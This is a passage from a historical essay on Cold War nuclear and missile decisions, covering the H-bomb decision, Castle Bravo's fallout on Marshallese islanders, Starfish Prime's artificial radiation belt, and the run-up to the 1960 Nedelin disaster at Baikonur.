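Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, had urged his colleagues in early October to respond to the Soviet bomb with a leap in weaponry. In November he wrote to Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up such a weapon on moral grounds. Strauss and Gordon Dean favoured the Super, and the other three commissioners opposed it.

Teller spent the autumn recruiting physicists and talking to politicians. He believed the United States would be helpless if the Russians had a Super and the Americans didn't. John Manley, the advisory committee's secretary, remembered Teller betting him that without a crash programme Teller would be a prisoner of the Russians, in America, within five years. Manley's recollection fits what Teller was writing at the time.

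In papers from November 1949 and January 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the United States would be in an intolerable position if only the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb. They thought it would look like weakness if the United States alone gave up the bomb, and that it was folly to call one weapon more immoral than another when war itself was immoral.

Both sides were guessing about the Soviets. The Joint Chiefs could argue for the hydrogen bomb just because the Soviets might build one, but the six scientists who opposed it needed some confidence that the United States could bear to come second. The case for going ahead was therefore much easier to make to a president.

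### Seven minutes on 31 January

Truman sought advice on the Super from Dean Acheson, the secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence; and David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, who opposed it. They recommended finding out whether it would work and reviewing American strategy at the same time. They took their paper to the White House on 31 January 1950 and met Truman for about seven minutes.

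According to the best-known account, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When the others said they could, he replied that there was no choice. R. Gordon Arneson, an aide to Acheson, published this account in 1969, nineteen years after the decision.

Lilienthal's diary, written much closer to the event, records a different reason for Truman's decision. Lilienthal had begun to explain his doubts when Truman cut him short. A senator had blurted out the secret of the superbomb on television in November, and Truman said there had been so much excitement in Congress and elsewhere since then that he really had no alternative. The two accounts are compatible, and Truman may well have given both reasons, but Lilienthal's has him responding largely to Americans' fear of the Soviet Union rather than to the Soviet Union itself, as in Arneson's.

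If Arneson is right, the question was also a poor one. Whether the Russians could build a Super did not settle whether they would soon, or how much it would matter if they did so first. (How far they had actually got, and whether the United States could safely have waited, belong to the later comparison of rivals.)

Truman announced that he had directed the AEC to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Within days the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, and in March Truman made the work even more urgent.

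Calculations during 1950 indicated that the design under debate would fizzle. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses the fusion fuel before it ignites.

### What the first hydrogen bomb seemed to teach

The United States tested that idea on 1 November 1952, in a shot called Mike at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) covers the events before and after it. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and much of their history defends the men who ran the tests, but it draws on a great many original documents.

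The planners expected Mike to yield 10 megatons, with an outside chance of 50. They considered the old question of whether the explosion might ignite the air, and also whether it might trigger an underwater landslide and a tsunami. At a meeting in Chicago that September, oceanographers said they could by no means rule out a tsunami. The participants judged the chance too small to justify changing the test much, but recommended precautions and, if necessary, a warning to populated areas. An Air Force major and an astronomer also studied whether dust from the explosion might cool the whole earth, and found no appreciable risk.

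Mike yielded 10.4 megatons, and none of this happened. The people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, had spent the test aboard a ship as a precaution, and no fallout reached their home.

Survey teams could account for only about 5 per cent of Mike's radioactive debris. One explanation was that the cloud had carried the rest into the stratosphere, the calm layer of air that begins at about 60,000 feet in the tropics, where it would stay until it was harmless. Experts at a meeting in December 1953 recognised that the missing debris might equally have fallen into the sea where nobody was measuring.

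Planning for the next test series, Operation Castle, was already under way. Budgets were tight, and the Mike test had made the earlier precautions look excessive. The guidance for Castle called for every effort "to eliminate the necessity for evacuation of native populations".

Mike was also no use as a weapon, because it weighed 80,000 pounds, filled a three-storey building and needed refrigeration to keep its deuterium liquid. After the Soviet Union tested a half-megaton device in August 1953 that was small enough for a bomber to carry, the United States redirected Castle towards producing a usable hydrogen bomb as soon as possible.

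### Fifteen megatons

Castle's first shot, Bravo, took place on an artificial islet on the reef of Bikini atoll. Its fuel was lithium deuteride, which the Nuclear Museum notes is a solid that needs no refrigeration. The compound contains deuterium, and neutrons can split its lithium to make tritium.

Lithium comes in two forms, lithium-6 and the much more common lithium-7, which has one more neutron. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium. The tritium then fuses with deuterium, releasing a lot of energy and a very fast neutron. The designers were counting on these reactions. Separating the two forms is slow and expensive, so they settled for fuel in which about 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6.

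Bravo's designers treated the lithium-7 that made up 60 per cent of the lithium in its fuel as inert. They expected a lithium-7 nucleus to absorb a neutron occasionally and become lithium-8, which takes most of a second to decay, far longer than the explosion lasts. They overlooked how fast the neutrons from fusion would be. Neutrons with that much energy also split lithium-7, producing helium, tritium and another neutron that can cause further reactions. The extra tritium led to more fusion and more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium in the bomb's casing. Fission of that uranium supplied about two thirds of the final energy. The earlier Mike test had not revealed the problem because it burned liquid deuterium and contained no lithium fuel.

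Bravo yielded 15 megatons, two and a half times the 6 megatons that planners had expected, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Bernstein's *What You Always Wanted To Know About Nuclear Weapons* (2009) puts the yield at three times the expected figure. By either account, some of the best weapon designers in the world made a serious mistake, which is relevant to the later question of how often expert calculations fail.

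The yield was not a complete surprise, though. The task force running the test had asked Los Alamos for the highest possible yield as well as the likely one, and a radio message on 18 February gave the upper limit as about 15 megatons, "not expected" but to be allowed for in safety planning. The task force's rule was to protect equipment against the likely yield and people against the maximum. William Ogle, who led its scientific group, had set the distances for aircraft using an even higher figure of his own, which may have saved the crews.

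### The decision to fire

By 27 February, preparations were complete except for the wait for suitable weather. To forecast fallout, the planners needed to know the wind at every height the cloud would reach. Near the surface at Bikini, the trade winds blow west over open sea. Winds were forecast to blow north-east between about 20,000 and 55,000 feet, and west again above 60,000 feet. Rongelap, one of the nearest inhabited atolls, was a little over 100 miles east and slightly south of Bikini, so a cloud moving north-east ought to miss it.

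The radiation-safety staff then predicted where the debris would land. They assumed a column of dust 15 miles wide, reaching up to the base of the stratosphere, with particles falling at 5,000 feet an hour. Dust from higher up would take more than 12 hours to land, and they expected it to be thin and weak by then. As safety margins, they counted 12 hours of fallout instead of the six they expected from experience, included finer dust than before, and widened the danger sector.

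At the midnight briefing the forecast had changed for the air between 5,000 and 15,000 feet, where the wind was now light and variable. To be safe, the staff assumed the worst case, a 10-knot wind blowing east. That pointed the combined winds at Rongelap and at Rongerik, where the task force had a weather station. The officers discussed Rongelap by name. They decided that the fallout would need 12 to 15 hours to get there, and that it would therefore not arrive in dangerous amounts. (Twelve hours was also where their own safety margin ended.)

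They did change the outlook for Bikini itself to unfavourable, and moved the smaller ships from 30 miles away to 50. *The Bravo Accident* reports that the ships moved another 50 miles out, but the task force's own papers indicate the shorter move. After a last briefing at 4.30, Major General Percy Clarkson, the commander, and Alvin Graves, his scientific director, let the test go ahead. Bravo exploded at 6.45 on the morning of 1 March 1954.

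The race with the Soviet Union explains why Bravo took place in early 1954, but there is less evidence that haste determined the day. The winds had been somewhat better on 27 and 28 February, when the device was already in place, but Clarkson's orders forbade him to fire before 1 March. Graves complained afterwards that he would rather get a shot ready and fire it when the weather suited.

### Where the fallout went

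The explosion pulverised about ten million tons of coral and drew it into the fireball. Within ten minutes the head of the cloud, far above the narrow column the staff had assumed, was 75 miles across and still growing. Much of the debris was heavy grit, with some grains half a millimetre wide, and it fell quickly out of the stratosphere over a huge area.

The fallout began on Rongelap late that morning. The schoolteacher, Billiet Edmond, remembered dismissing his class and going outside to find powder falling on the trees. Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, guessed what it was and closed the wells.

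The task force took much longer to understand what had happened. On Rongerik an automatic recorder went off its scale before three in the afternoon, but the weathermen there had no training in reading it. An aircraft that should have checked the area never flew there, so it reported nothing. Requests for two survey flights that evening sat in the command ship's radio room for about 12 hours. Even Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that by nine o'clock that night headquarters had enough information to know both atolls needed evacuating. The delay mattered because fallout is most radioactive in its first hours.

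The table gives their dose estimates in roentgens, the unit then used for gamma-ray exposure. Without treatment, about 400 roentgens received over a short time kills roughly half the people exposed. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the task force limited its own members to 3.9 roentgens in any 13 weeks.

| Place | Miles from Bravo | People | Dose (roentgens) | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
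| Lucky Dragon (fishing boat) | 85 | 23 | 100 to 500 | Reached Japan 14 March |
| Ailinginae | 90 | 18 | 80 | 3 March |
| Rongelap | 125 | 64 | 130 | 3 March |
| Rongerik (American weather station) | 155 | 28 | 78 | 2 March |
| Utirik | 315 | 157 | 17 | 4 March |
| Ailuk | 315 | About 400 | 13, over a lifetime | Never |

Many of the Rongelap people were sick, and over the following weeks they developed skin burns, their hair fell out, and their blood counts dropped. The uninhabited northern islands of their atoll received potentially lethal amounts of fallout. Utirik's people showed no immediate illness. The commanders left the people of Ailuk on their atoll, although two destroyers were available and the commanders knew the islanders would receive several times the task force's own radiation limit. Evacuation was also risky, since rafts had nearly overturned in the surf at Utirik, but Kunkle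 and Ristvet think leaving the islanders there was arguably wrong.

The Lucky Dragon's crew didn't know what the ash was. The Nuclear Museum places the boat inside the security zone, while Kunkle and Ristvet put it about 25 miles outside. The AEC had drawn that zone to stop foreigners from measuring the bombs, so it had little to do with fallout. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died on 23 September. American doctors blamed a blood infection and the dozens of transfusions his Japanese doctors had given him. They may have been right about the immediate cause, but he would not have needed the transfusions without the fallout.

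The Rongelap people went home in 1957, although doctors had advised that they receive no further radiation for at least 12 years. They left again in 1985 because they no longer believed the island was safe. The National Cancer Institute later projected that fallout might account for 55 per cent of all cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and Ailinginae. The estimate for all Marshallese alive between 1948 and 1970 is up to 1.6 per cent.

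### The rest of the series

Castle continued with five more tests. The government enlarged the closed area around the test site roughly tenfold, kept the islanders away, and moved the men who had been living on Bikini onto ships. Survey teams began sampling the open ocean, and after the Yankee test in May they mapped a large bomb's fallout at sea for the first time.

Lithium-7 then proved useful to the designers. The next shot, Romeo, used ordinary lithium, almost all of it lithium-7, and yielded 11 megatons, compared with the roughly 4 they had first expected. Because the new fuel clearly worked, Graves and Ogle cancelled a refrigerated device that was already assembled on the site and might have been the most powerful American bomb ever tested.

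Even after Bravo, the planners had not learned to keep fallout off Rongelap. All the later Castle tests left some there, and the Romeo test alone would have given a resident 11 roentgens, nearly three times the task force's limit. The residents avoided this exposure because they had already been evacuated.

### Bad luck, negligence or secrecy

Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, blamed the wind, telling reporters on 31 March 1954 that it had failed to follow the predictions and had shifted south. *The Bravo Accident* gives the same explanation. The task force's records contradict him. Clarkson and Graves wrote on 12 April that the forecast had been essentially correct. The important upper winds were about ten degrees off, in the wrong direction but within normal error. The weather officers complained that Strauss had made them look incompetent.

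Critics have argued that the commanders knew the wind was blowing towards Rongelap and fired anyway. The midnight briefing gives them some support, as does the fact that the commanders moved the ships but not the islanders. But the low winds that worried people at midnight probably did little harm, because dust caught in them would have drifted perhaps 20 miles east before dropping into the trade winds and coming back. The grit on Rongelap came from the top of the cloud. The ocean survey after Yankee fits that explanation, and so do flights through similar clouds in 1956, which found the head five to ten times as radioactive as the stem.

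Months before Bravo, Navy scientists scaled up a small Nevada test and predicted that the inhabited atolls would be well clear of the fallout. Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Norair Lulejian nevertheless claimed later that simply scaling up such a test would have predicted the disaster.

The case for negligence is stronger against the planning than against the decision that night. Harold Plank, who had directed the sampling flights through Mike's cloud, reported in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from the cloud's stratospheric head. The staff agreed that they should not rely on the stratosphere to trap debris without proof, but then adopted a method that ignored any debris there. In December Clarkson warned the Navy's Pacific command of a remote possibility of fallout on populated atolls, but the command still declined to keep ships standing by for an evacuation. Before Mike, the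 planners had moved the nearest islanders because they did not know what would happen. They stopped taking this precaution after Mike, although its results were puzzling and they still did not know what the next test would do.

The most serious accusation is that the United States deliberately exposed the islanders to fallout. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Remembering Castle Bravo* argues that declassified documents cast doubt on the claim that it was an accident. Tony de Brum, a Marshallese senator, pointed to a planning paper dated November 1953 that lists Project 4.1, the medical study of the exposed islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet answer that a clerk added that entry as a correction in April 1954, and that several other plans from before the test contain no human or animal experiments. The letter setting up the project dates from 8 March, a week after the explosion. On this evidence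 the study was opportunistic. The head of the Los Alamos health division wrote that luck had given them "unusually good results on humans", which helps explain why many islanders did not believe the exposure was accidental.

Secrecy after the test is much easier to establish. The AEC at first planned to say nothing about the evacuation unless forced to, even though Graves objected that this would look furtive, and the medical team had orders not to discuss its work with outsiders. An early plan also called for recording the discussions in the command ship's radiation office, but the official file contains no transcripts. Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that the planners may have dropped the requirement before the test, or that somebody may have left the transcripts out because they reflected badly on the commanders.

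## Nuclear explosions in space, 1958–1962

Once both sides were planning long-range missiles, American officers began considering how to shoot them down. The interceptors of the 1950s could not steer accurately enough to hit a warhead, so the Army planned to explode a nuclear weapon near it, high above the ground. Nobody knew much about how the explosion would affect the air. If it made the air opaque to radio waves, the defenders' radar could not detect the next missile. In the spring of 1962, Time magazine was still reporting that a single nuclear weapon, possibly one of the base's own, might blind the radar of an elaborate missile base.

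In October 1957, Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory, suggested that the Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons from a nuclear explosion in space. He hoped that enough bombs could build up a shell of electrons around the planet that would disable Soviet warheads passing through it.

These were the main tests, with the time for which instruments could still find the electrons each one left behind:

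| Test | Date | Height (km) | Yield | Trapped electrons lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teak | 1 August 1958 | 77 | 3.8 megatons | Several days |
| Orange | 12 August 1958 | 43 | 3.8 megatons | Faint traces only |
| Argus (three shots) | 27 August to 6 September 1958 | 200 to 540 | 1 to 2 kilotons each | Several weeks |
| Starfish Prime | 9 July 1962 | 400 | 1.4 megatons | Years |
| Soviet tests (three) | 22 October to 1 November 1962 | 60 to 290 | Two announced as under a megaton, one as a megaton | Weeks to months |

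### Why Teak and Orange left Bikini

The planners first meant to explode Teak and Orange over Bikini, and they worried that the flashes could blind people. In thin air a fireball gives off its light in a very short pulse, and much of it can reach the retina before a person can blink. Hoerlin (1976), in *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences*, recalled discussing the problem in May 1957 with William Ogle, who had set the aircraft distances for Bravo. Hoerlin worked on these tests at Los Alamos and tends to defend them.

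In March 1958 Ogle warned the task force's commander that on an exceptionally clear day Teak could burn the eyes of people 540 miles away. About 11,000 people lived within 400 nautical miles of Bikini. Many fished at night and would probably see the rocket going up and watch it until it exploded. The task force could not keep track of people on 20 islands or get goggles to all of them. On 9 April it moved both tests to Johnston Island, a nearly empty American atoll south-west of Hawaii.

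The planners estimated the harm a year in advance, assumed the worst case and moved the bombs. At Bravo four years earlier, the commanders had moved their ships but left the islanders where they were. The planners' estimate of the safe distance also held up well. Hoerlin later put the distance at 450 miles, using measurements from the test and a stricter limit for eye exposure.

The move did not prevent every injury. After Teak, Hoerlin saw birds hopping on the docks at Johnston Island, either blinded or unable to dive for fish because the heat had boiled the oils off their feathers. The task force hid the bird refuge behind a smoke screen for Orange. During a test in October 1962, two servicemen about 30 miles from the explosion suffered eye injuries while not wearing their goggles. One recovered most of his sight, but the other did not, and the Navy discharged him with a 30 per cent disability.

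The explosions disrupted radio over a much wider area than they endangered eyesight. Teak's debris rose to about 500 km in 20 minutes, and its gamma rays knocked electrons loose in a layer of the upper atmosphere, making that layer absorb more radio waves. Johnston Island lost contact with the outside world for hours. One of the first messages to get through in the morning was "Are you still there?" Honolulu suspended air services for many hours. On Rarotonga, in the Cook Islands, nobody could pick up medium-wave stations at night for about five days after Teak and a week after Orange. Military radar works at higher frequencies, which are less affected, so the tests did not settle the Army's question.

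### How a bomb makes a radiation belt

Christofilos worked on fusion power, where physicists use magnetic fields to hold gas that would melt any solid container. He reasoned that the Earth's magnetic field could hold particles the same way. Hess (1963) explained the process in *The Man-Made Radiation Belts*.

When a uranium nucleus splits, its two fragments are unstable and together emit about six fast electrons. The debris of a bomb in space flies apart at around 500 km a second, so many of these electrons are released far from the explosion. The Earth's magnetic field makes each electron spiral along a field line towards one of the poles, where the field is stronger and pushes it back. The electron bounces between the northern and southern hemispheres about once a second, and drifts eastwards around the Earth in about an hour. Within a few hours, the electrons from one bomb spread into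 a shell around the whole planet.

Electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field are lost quickly if they dip low enough to scatter off air. Those on field lines that reach far into space are also lost quickly, apparently because waves in the magnetic field disturb them. Between these regions, roughly 2,000 km above the equator, an electron can last for more than a year.

In Argus, the Navy launched three small bombs on rockets from a ship in the South Atlantic, four months after the decision to go ahead. By then the physicist James Van Allen had used the first American satellites to discover that the Earth had natural belts of trapped particles. Smithsonian magazine's *Going Nuclear Over the Pacific* (2012) describes the military's plan as an attempt to blow these belts up. Hess's account fits Christofilos's idea much better. He says that the Argus explosions were meant to put new particles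 into the Earth's magnetic field, and that the planning was well under way before Van Allen's discovery.

Each Argus shot produced a shell of electrons 90 to 150 km thick that lasted for weeks. In November, President Eisenhower's science adviser, Killian (1958), called the experiment "probably the most spectacular ever conducted" in *Preliminary Results of the ARGUS Experiment* and told the president that it had confirmed several effects of military importance. Hoerlin later judged its military significance to be limited. The shells held far too few electrons to stop a missile. The government published the results in 1959.

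### What scientists expected in 1962

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing at the end of 1958, and the Soviet Union started again in September 1961. The new American series was to include a bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the Argus bombs, exploded 400 km up. A widely circulated press report predicted that the explosion might erase the inner Van Allen belt.

Bernard Lovell, who directed the Jodrell Bank radio observatory in England, said that scientists studying the solar system would be "filled with dismay". Martin Ryle, a radio astronomer at Cambridge, thought the effects would probably be irreversible. Fred Hoyle, another British astronomer, said that a damaged belt would soon repair itself. Van Allen looked forward to "a magnificent experiment".

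On 9 May 1962, a reporter asked Kennedy about the test. He replied, "Van Allen says it's not going to affect the belt, and it's his!" The transcript, *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1962), records laughter. Kennedy then said more seriously that he had read the protests and would decide only after careful scientific review.

The Atomic Energy Commission released the findings of a panel of American scientists on 28 May. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1962), two of the planned shots concerned the panel. It expected the higher, less powerful one to distort Earth's magnetic field for less than an hour and dislodge only a few per cent of the natural particles nearby. The intensity of the electrons from the bomb itself "should not be large", and the panel expected them to stay in a thin shell and most to vanish within hours or days. It based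 these predictions on theory and the Argus tests.

Britain's science minister was more careful than any of them. On 7 May, he told Parliament through a colleague that he did not have enough evidence to predict how much the test would affect the belts, or for how long (Hansard, 1962).

### Starfish Prime

The first attempt, Starfish, failed on 20 June, when its Thor rocket broke up after launch. The crew destroyed the warhead in flight, without a nuclear explosion, and radioactive debris fell on Johnston Island. Kennedy met his advisers about the tests that day. They agreed on a repeat, Starfish Prime, with a target date of 4 July (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum of the President's Decisions, June 20*, 1962). Kennedy wanted the whole series finished by 20 July.

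That schedule was tight, partly because officials wanted to get the tests over with. CIA director McCone (1962) noted in *Memorandum for the Record* that those at the meeting thought it undesirable to prolong the operation into August for one further shot.

Starfish Prime exploded late in the evening of 8 July, Hawaii time (9 July in Greenwich). Hotels in Hawaii held rooftop parties. The sky turned red, green and white as debris and electrons travelled along the Earth's magnetic field into the atmosphere, and people saw the glow as far away as New Zealand.

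The explosion also put out street lights on Oahu, Hawaii, more than 800 miles away, and probably caused a microwave telephone link on Kauai to fail. It did this by producing a pulse of radio energy. Gamma rays from the bomb knocked electrons out of the air 20 to 40 km up, and the Earth's magnetic field bent their paths all at once, so a huge area of the upper air acted as an aerial for less than a microsecond. Smithsonian magazine reports that the pulse was much larger than scientists had expected. The damage was slight, and John Malik, who wrote this part of Hoerlin's review, found no rise in radio or television repairs. He warned, however, that transistor circuits would be more vulnerable than the valves of 1962.

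### The new belt

A day later, scientists were inclined to doubt that the test had measurably affected the belt, the New Zealand Press Association reported in *Two Weeks Before Bomb Effect Known*. On 20 August Van Allen told reporters that the test had "considerably increased" the radiation in the belt's lower reaches, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Van Allen Says Radiation Greater*. He could compare the radiation before and after the test using Injun, a satellite that his laboratory had equipped and that had been in orbit for a year.

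At the belt's peak, he measured about 1.4 billion electrons a second crossing each square centimetre. Hess wrote that the natural flow of electrons energetic enough to do much harm rarely exceeded 100,000, so the new belt was thousands of times as intense.

The radiation ruined solar cells first. Each electron that hits a cell damages it slightly, and a satellite of normal design stops working properly when its cells fall to about 80 per cent of their planned output.

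- Ariel, a joint British and American satellite, began to fail four days after the test. It was the first satellite Britain had ever had, and British astronomers had been the loudest opponents of the explosion.
- Transit 4B, an American navigation satellite, stopped transmitting on 2 August.
- TRAAC, an American research satellite, lasted until the middle of August.
- Telstar, which AT&T launched the day after the test to relay television and telephone calls, had tougher solar cells, but the radiation damaged its transistors. It fell silent on 23 November, answered again on 3 January 1963, according to a chronology from NASA (2023), and stopped for good in February.

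Counts of the losses vary. Hoerlin counted three damaged satellites, while Stassinopoulos (2015), in *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test*, counted seven lost within months. The cause of an ageing satellite's failure isn't always clear, and natural radiation had already weakened TRAAC.

The next American to orbit, in October, received less radiation than some chest X-rays give, but his orbit was low. Hess calculated that an astronaut orbiting 1,000 miles up, in the dense part of the belt, would receive about 24 roentgens an hour even behind heavy shielding, a fatal dose within a day.

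### How wrong the forecasts were

Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his memoirs that the result "contravened all our predictions". Stassinopoulos reports an estimate that the bomb gave the Telstar satellite 100 times the radiation dose its designers had expected.

The panel's estimate of how long the belt would last was about as wrong. Van Allen (1963), in *Further Observations on the Starfish and Soviet Artificial Radiation Belts*, found that electrons in the most durable part of the belt had a mean lifetime of about 16 months, and that about 10 per cent of all the trapped electrons remained after a year. That lifetime is again at least a hundred times longer than the panel's "hours or days", if the panel expected about the same from Starfish Prime as from the smaller shot the Federation described. Van Allen thought the last traces would be gone by 1969,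 but Gutierrez (2021), in *Why the U.S. once set off a nuclear bomb in space*, says the belt lasted at least ten years.

Hess pointed out that nobody should have been surprised that a belt formed, since Argus had made three. But the forecasters got its strength and size wrong. They seem to have expected another thin shell like those from Argus. Instead, some of Starfish Prime's debris shot straight across the magnetic field in jets, reaching heights of 1,000 to 2,000 km, and released electrons on many field lines at once. Van Allen estimated that only about 3 per cent of the electrons the bomb made stayed trapped. As with Bravo's fallout, experts had misjudged a test by relying on an earlier one that was smaller or different.

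The astronomers had not predicted this either. Lovell and Ryle feared for the natural belt, and Hess found that it had hardly changed. The Harvard Crimson argued in September 1962 that the government could not plead a tragic mistake, because scientists had quarrelled beforehand. That seems too harsh as a criticism of the forecast, since the critics were mostly arguing over a different danger. It is fairer as a criticism of the decision, because serious scientists had said in public that the effects were uncertain. Lovell also objected that no country should do such things without international agreement, and that objection did not depend on getting the physics right.

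Within weeks the official estimates had gone from too low to too high. Government reports that autumn stated that about 40 per cent of the bomb's electrons had been trapped and might last about 100 years. The first figure was roughly ten times too high and the second at least ten times. In November 1963 Van Allen complained that satellite engineers were still designing to these numbers and urged the government to publish a correction.

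### The rest of the series

Kennedy had put off a decision on Urraca, a smaller bomb to be exploded at a height of 1,300 km. On 10 July, before anyone had measured the new radiation belt properly, he approved preparations for it. After satellites began to fail, James Webb, the head of NASA, appealed to Kennedy's science adviser and reportedly to Kennedy himself, who cancelled Urraca to spare the satellites still in orbit. Hoerlin called Webb's reaction "highly emotional" and wrote that Urraca would have added less than 1 per cent to the belt. He may well have been right, but he was writing 14 years later, and the people giving such assurances in July 1962 had just been badly wrong.

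The remaining tests went ahead at lower heights. Four of the seven Thor rockets that carried warheads from Johnston Island that year failed. The crew had destroyed one in early June, before the Starfish failure, after losing track of it. On 25 July a fuel valve stuck while the rocket for the Bluegill Prime test was still on its pad, and the crew destroyed it there. The warhead's conventional explosive scattered plutonium over the launch site, which workers spent weeks cleaning and rebuilding. The next attempt, on 15 October, failed in flight.

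None of these accidents set off a nuclear explosion, and the harm stayed on and around the island. The task force continued because the Army still needed its answer about radar. It exploded Bluegill on 25 October, on the fourth attempt, and finished the series in early November. None of these last shots created a lasting radiation belt.

The Soviet Union exploded nuclear weapons high over Kazakhstan on 22 October, 28 October and 1 November, so both countries were testing at the edge of space during the Cuban missile crisis. NASA launched a satellite to study the Starfish belt a few hours before the second Soviet test, and it also recorded that explosion. The Soviet belts were about a hundred times weaker than Starfish Prime's, and they decayed within weeks or a few months because their electrons were on magnetic field lines further from Earth.

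The Soviet tests did more damage on the ground, because people and power lines lay directly beneath them. Russian scientists described the damage publicly only after the Soviet Union collapsed. By their account, the test of 22 October disabled an overhead telephone line about 570 km long, blowing its fuses and surge protectors. They also reported that the pulse entered a buried power cable and started a fire at a power station in Karaganda.

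American, British and Soviet ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, and neither side has exploded a weapon in space since. Smithsonian magazine counts Starfish Prime among the reasons for the treaty, though fallout and fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably mattered more. Gutierrez notes that the United States learned from the test how to detect explosions in space, which made a ban there easier to police.

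Hess warned in 1963 that large explosions could make a belt more than 1,000 times as intense as Starfish Prime's, closing large regions of space to astronauts for long periods. Researchers are still working on ways to clear such belts. Geoff Reeves of Los Alamos has designed a satellite transmitter whose radio waves would push trapped electrons down into the atmosphere, and he told Gutierrez that it could remove a belt like Starfish Prime's in a couple of weeks.

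Whether that would work depends on how strongly waves scatter electrons. Greg Cunningham, also at Los Alamos, has found a mistake in the equations physicists had used for decades to calculate this. The Debrief's *Our Calculations on Nuclear Explosions in Space Have Been Wrong* reports that in some models the corrected scattering rates differ by orders of magnitude. The correction doesn't change what satellites measured in 1962, but it affects predictions of how long a belt from another explosion would last. Cunningham said the error went unnoticed for so long because nobody thought such highly cited researchers could have made it.

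## The R-16 missile explosion at Baikonur, 1960

At the end of the 1950s, when American officers were planning to shoot down Soviet missiles, the Soviet Union had only one type of ICBM, the R-7, designed by Sergei Korolev. It had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, but it made a poor weapon. It burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away at ordinary temperatures, so crews could fill the tanks only shortly before launch. The improved version, the R-7A, took more than 20 hours to prepare, according to Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, and an attacker could easily have destroyed it in that time.

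Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. Many Americans believed him and feared a missile gap, but Soviet commanders knew how few ICBMs they had. American missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey could already reach the European part of the Soviet Union.

Mikhail Yangel, a rival of Korolev's, designed the R-16 to use a fuel and an oxidiser, nitric acid, that both stay liquid at ordinary temperatures. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* says the missile could stand fuelled for a few days at a time, long enough to last through a crisis. The two liquids ignite as soon as they touch, are poisonous, and eat away the seals in pumps and valves. American crews who worked with the same kind of acid had orders to run if they saw a red cloud.

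### The anniversary

The first test flight was originally due in July 1961, and work was ahead of schedule. Then Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, decided to launch by 7 November 1960, the 43rd anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* takes this from the memoirs of Boris Chertok, a Soviet rocket designer.

Accounts differ on how willing Yangel was. According to *Nedelin Disaster*, an article on the website Aerospaceweb, he reluctantly agreed to deliver the missile in September 1960. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* describes him as impatient to show Khrushchev what his team could do. He had reason to hurry, because Korolev was developing another missile, the R-9, which still used liquid oxygen, and Yangel's side wanted to prove its propellants were better.

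The anniversary had no military significance. The missile was still a long way from entering service, and delaying its first flight by a few weeks would not have changed the military balance with the United States.

Yangel's team saved time in ways that mattered later. According to Lorenzo von Matterhorn's *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a rocketry forum post that draws heavily on Chertok, Yangel did without a practice model, so the crew who fuelled the R-16 were doing it for the first time. Yangel also failed to get Nikolai Pilyugin, who had designed most of the major Soviet guidance systems, so the job went to Boris Konoplev. Konoplev was a gifted but unsystematic radio engineer, and his control system reached the missile after little testing and with ambiguous instructions.

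A temporary State Commission ran the tests, as was usual for a new Soviet rocket. Nedelin chaired it, and Yangel was one of his deputies. The commander whose forces were to receive the missile therefore also decided when it was ready to fly, and he commanded the officers in charge of the launch site at Baikonur (then usually called Tyuratam).

### Three days on the pad

The first R-16 had given trouble since its tests at Baikonur began on 26 September. The crew declared the tests in the assembly building complete on 20 October, took the missile to the pad the next morning and filled its tanks on 23 October.

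Everyone who was not needed should have left before fuelling. About 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel. Major General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the range, did not feel able to enforce the rules against his commander.

Around the time fuelling finished, the crew found a leak of about 145 drops a minute. The managers judged it acceptable and assigned soldiers from a chemical unit to contain it.

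The next fault was more serious. Thin membranes in the pipes kept the propellants out of the engines until small explosive charges burst them. The designers had never made this mechanism reliable, and nobody could test a membrane without destroying it. Yangel therefore had technicians climb inside the missile to listen for the gurgle of liquid when the second stage's membranes burst. They wore no gas masks so that they could hear better.

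The operators sent the command, but a fault in the control panel caused it to burst membranes in the first stage instead. A few minutes later, the charges on the valves of one of the first-stage engines went off by themselves. Then the missile's electric power distributor failed.

Corrosive propellant could now get into the first stage's pipes, and the missile could stand fuelled for two days at most. The crew had no procedure for draining it. If they found a way, that missile would never fly, and the launch would probably miss the anniversary.

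According to Chertok, Lieutenant Colonel S. D. Titov, who was at the site, advised draining the tanks, making the missile safe and sending it back to the factory. Gerchik later said that his team had also proposed draining it. So the men who would have had to drain the missile seem to have thought it was possible, despite the lack of a procedure. Nedelin refused. "We'll modify the missile on the launch pad," he reportedly said. "The nation is waiting for us!" According to other reports, he shouted that there would be no chance for such things in a nuclear war.

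The R-16 was a prototype that had never flown, and no attack was expected. This point was fair for a missile in service, whose crews might have to repair it in a hurry with an attack on the way.

Nobody seems to have put a figure on the chance of an explosion.

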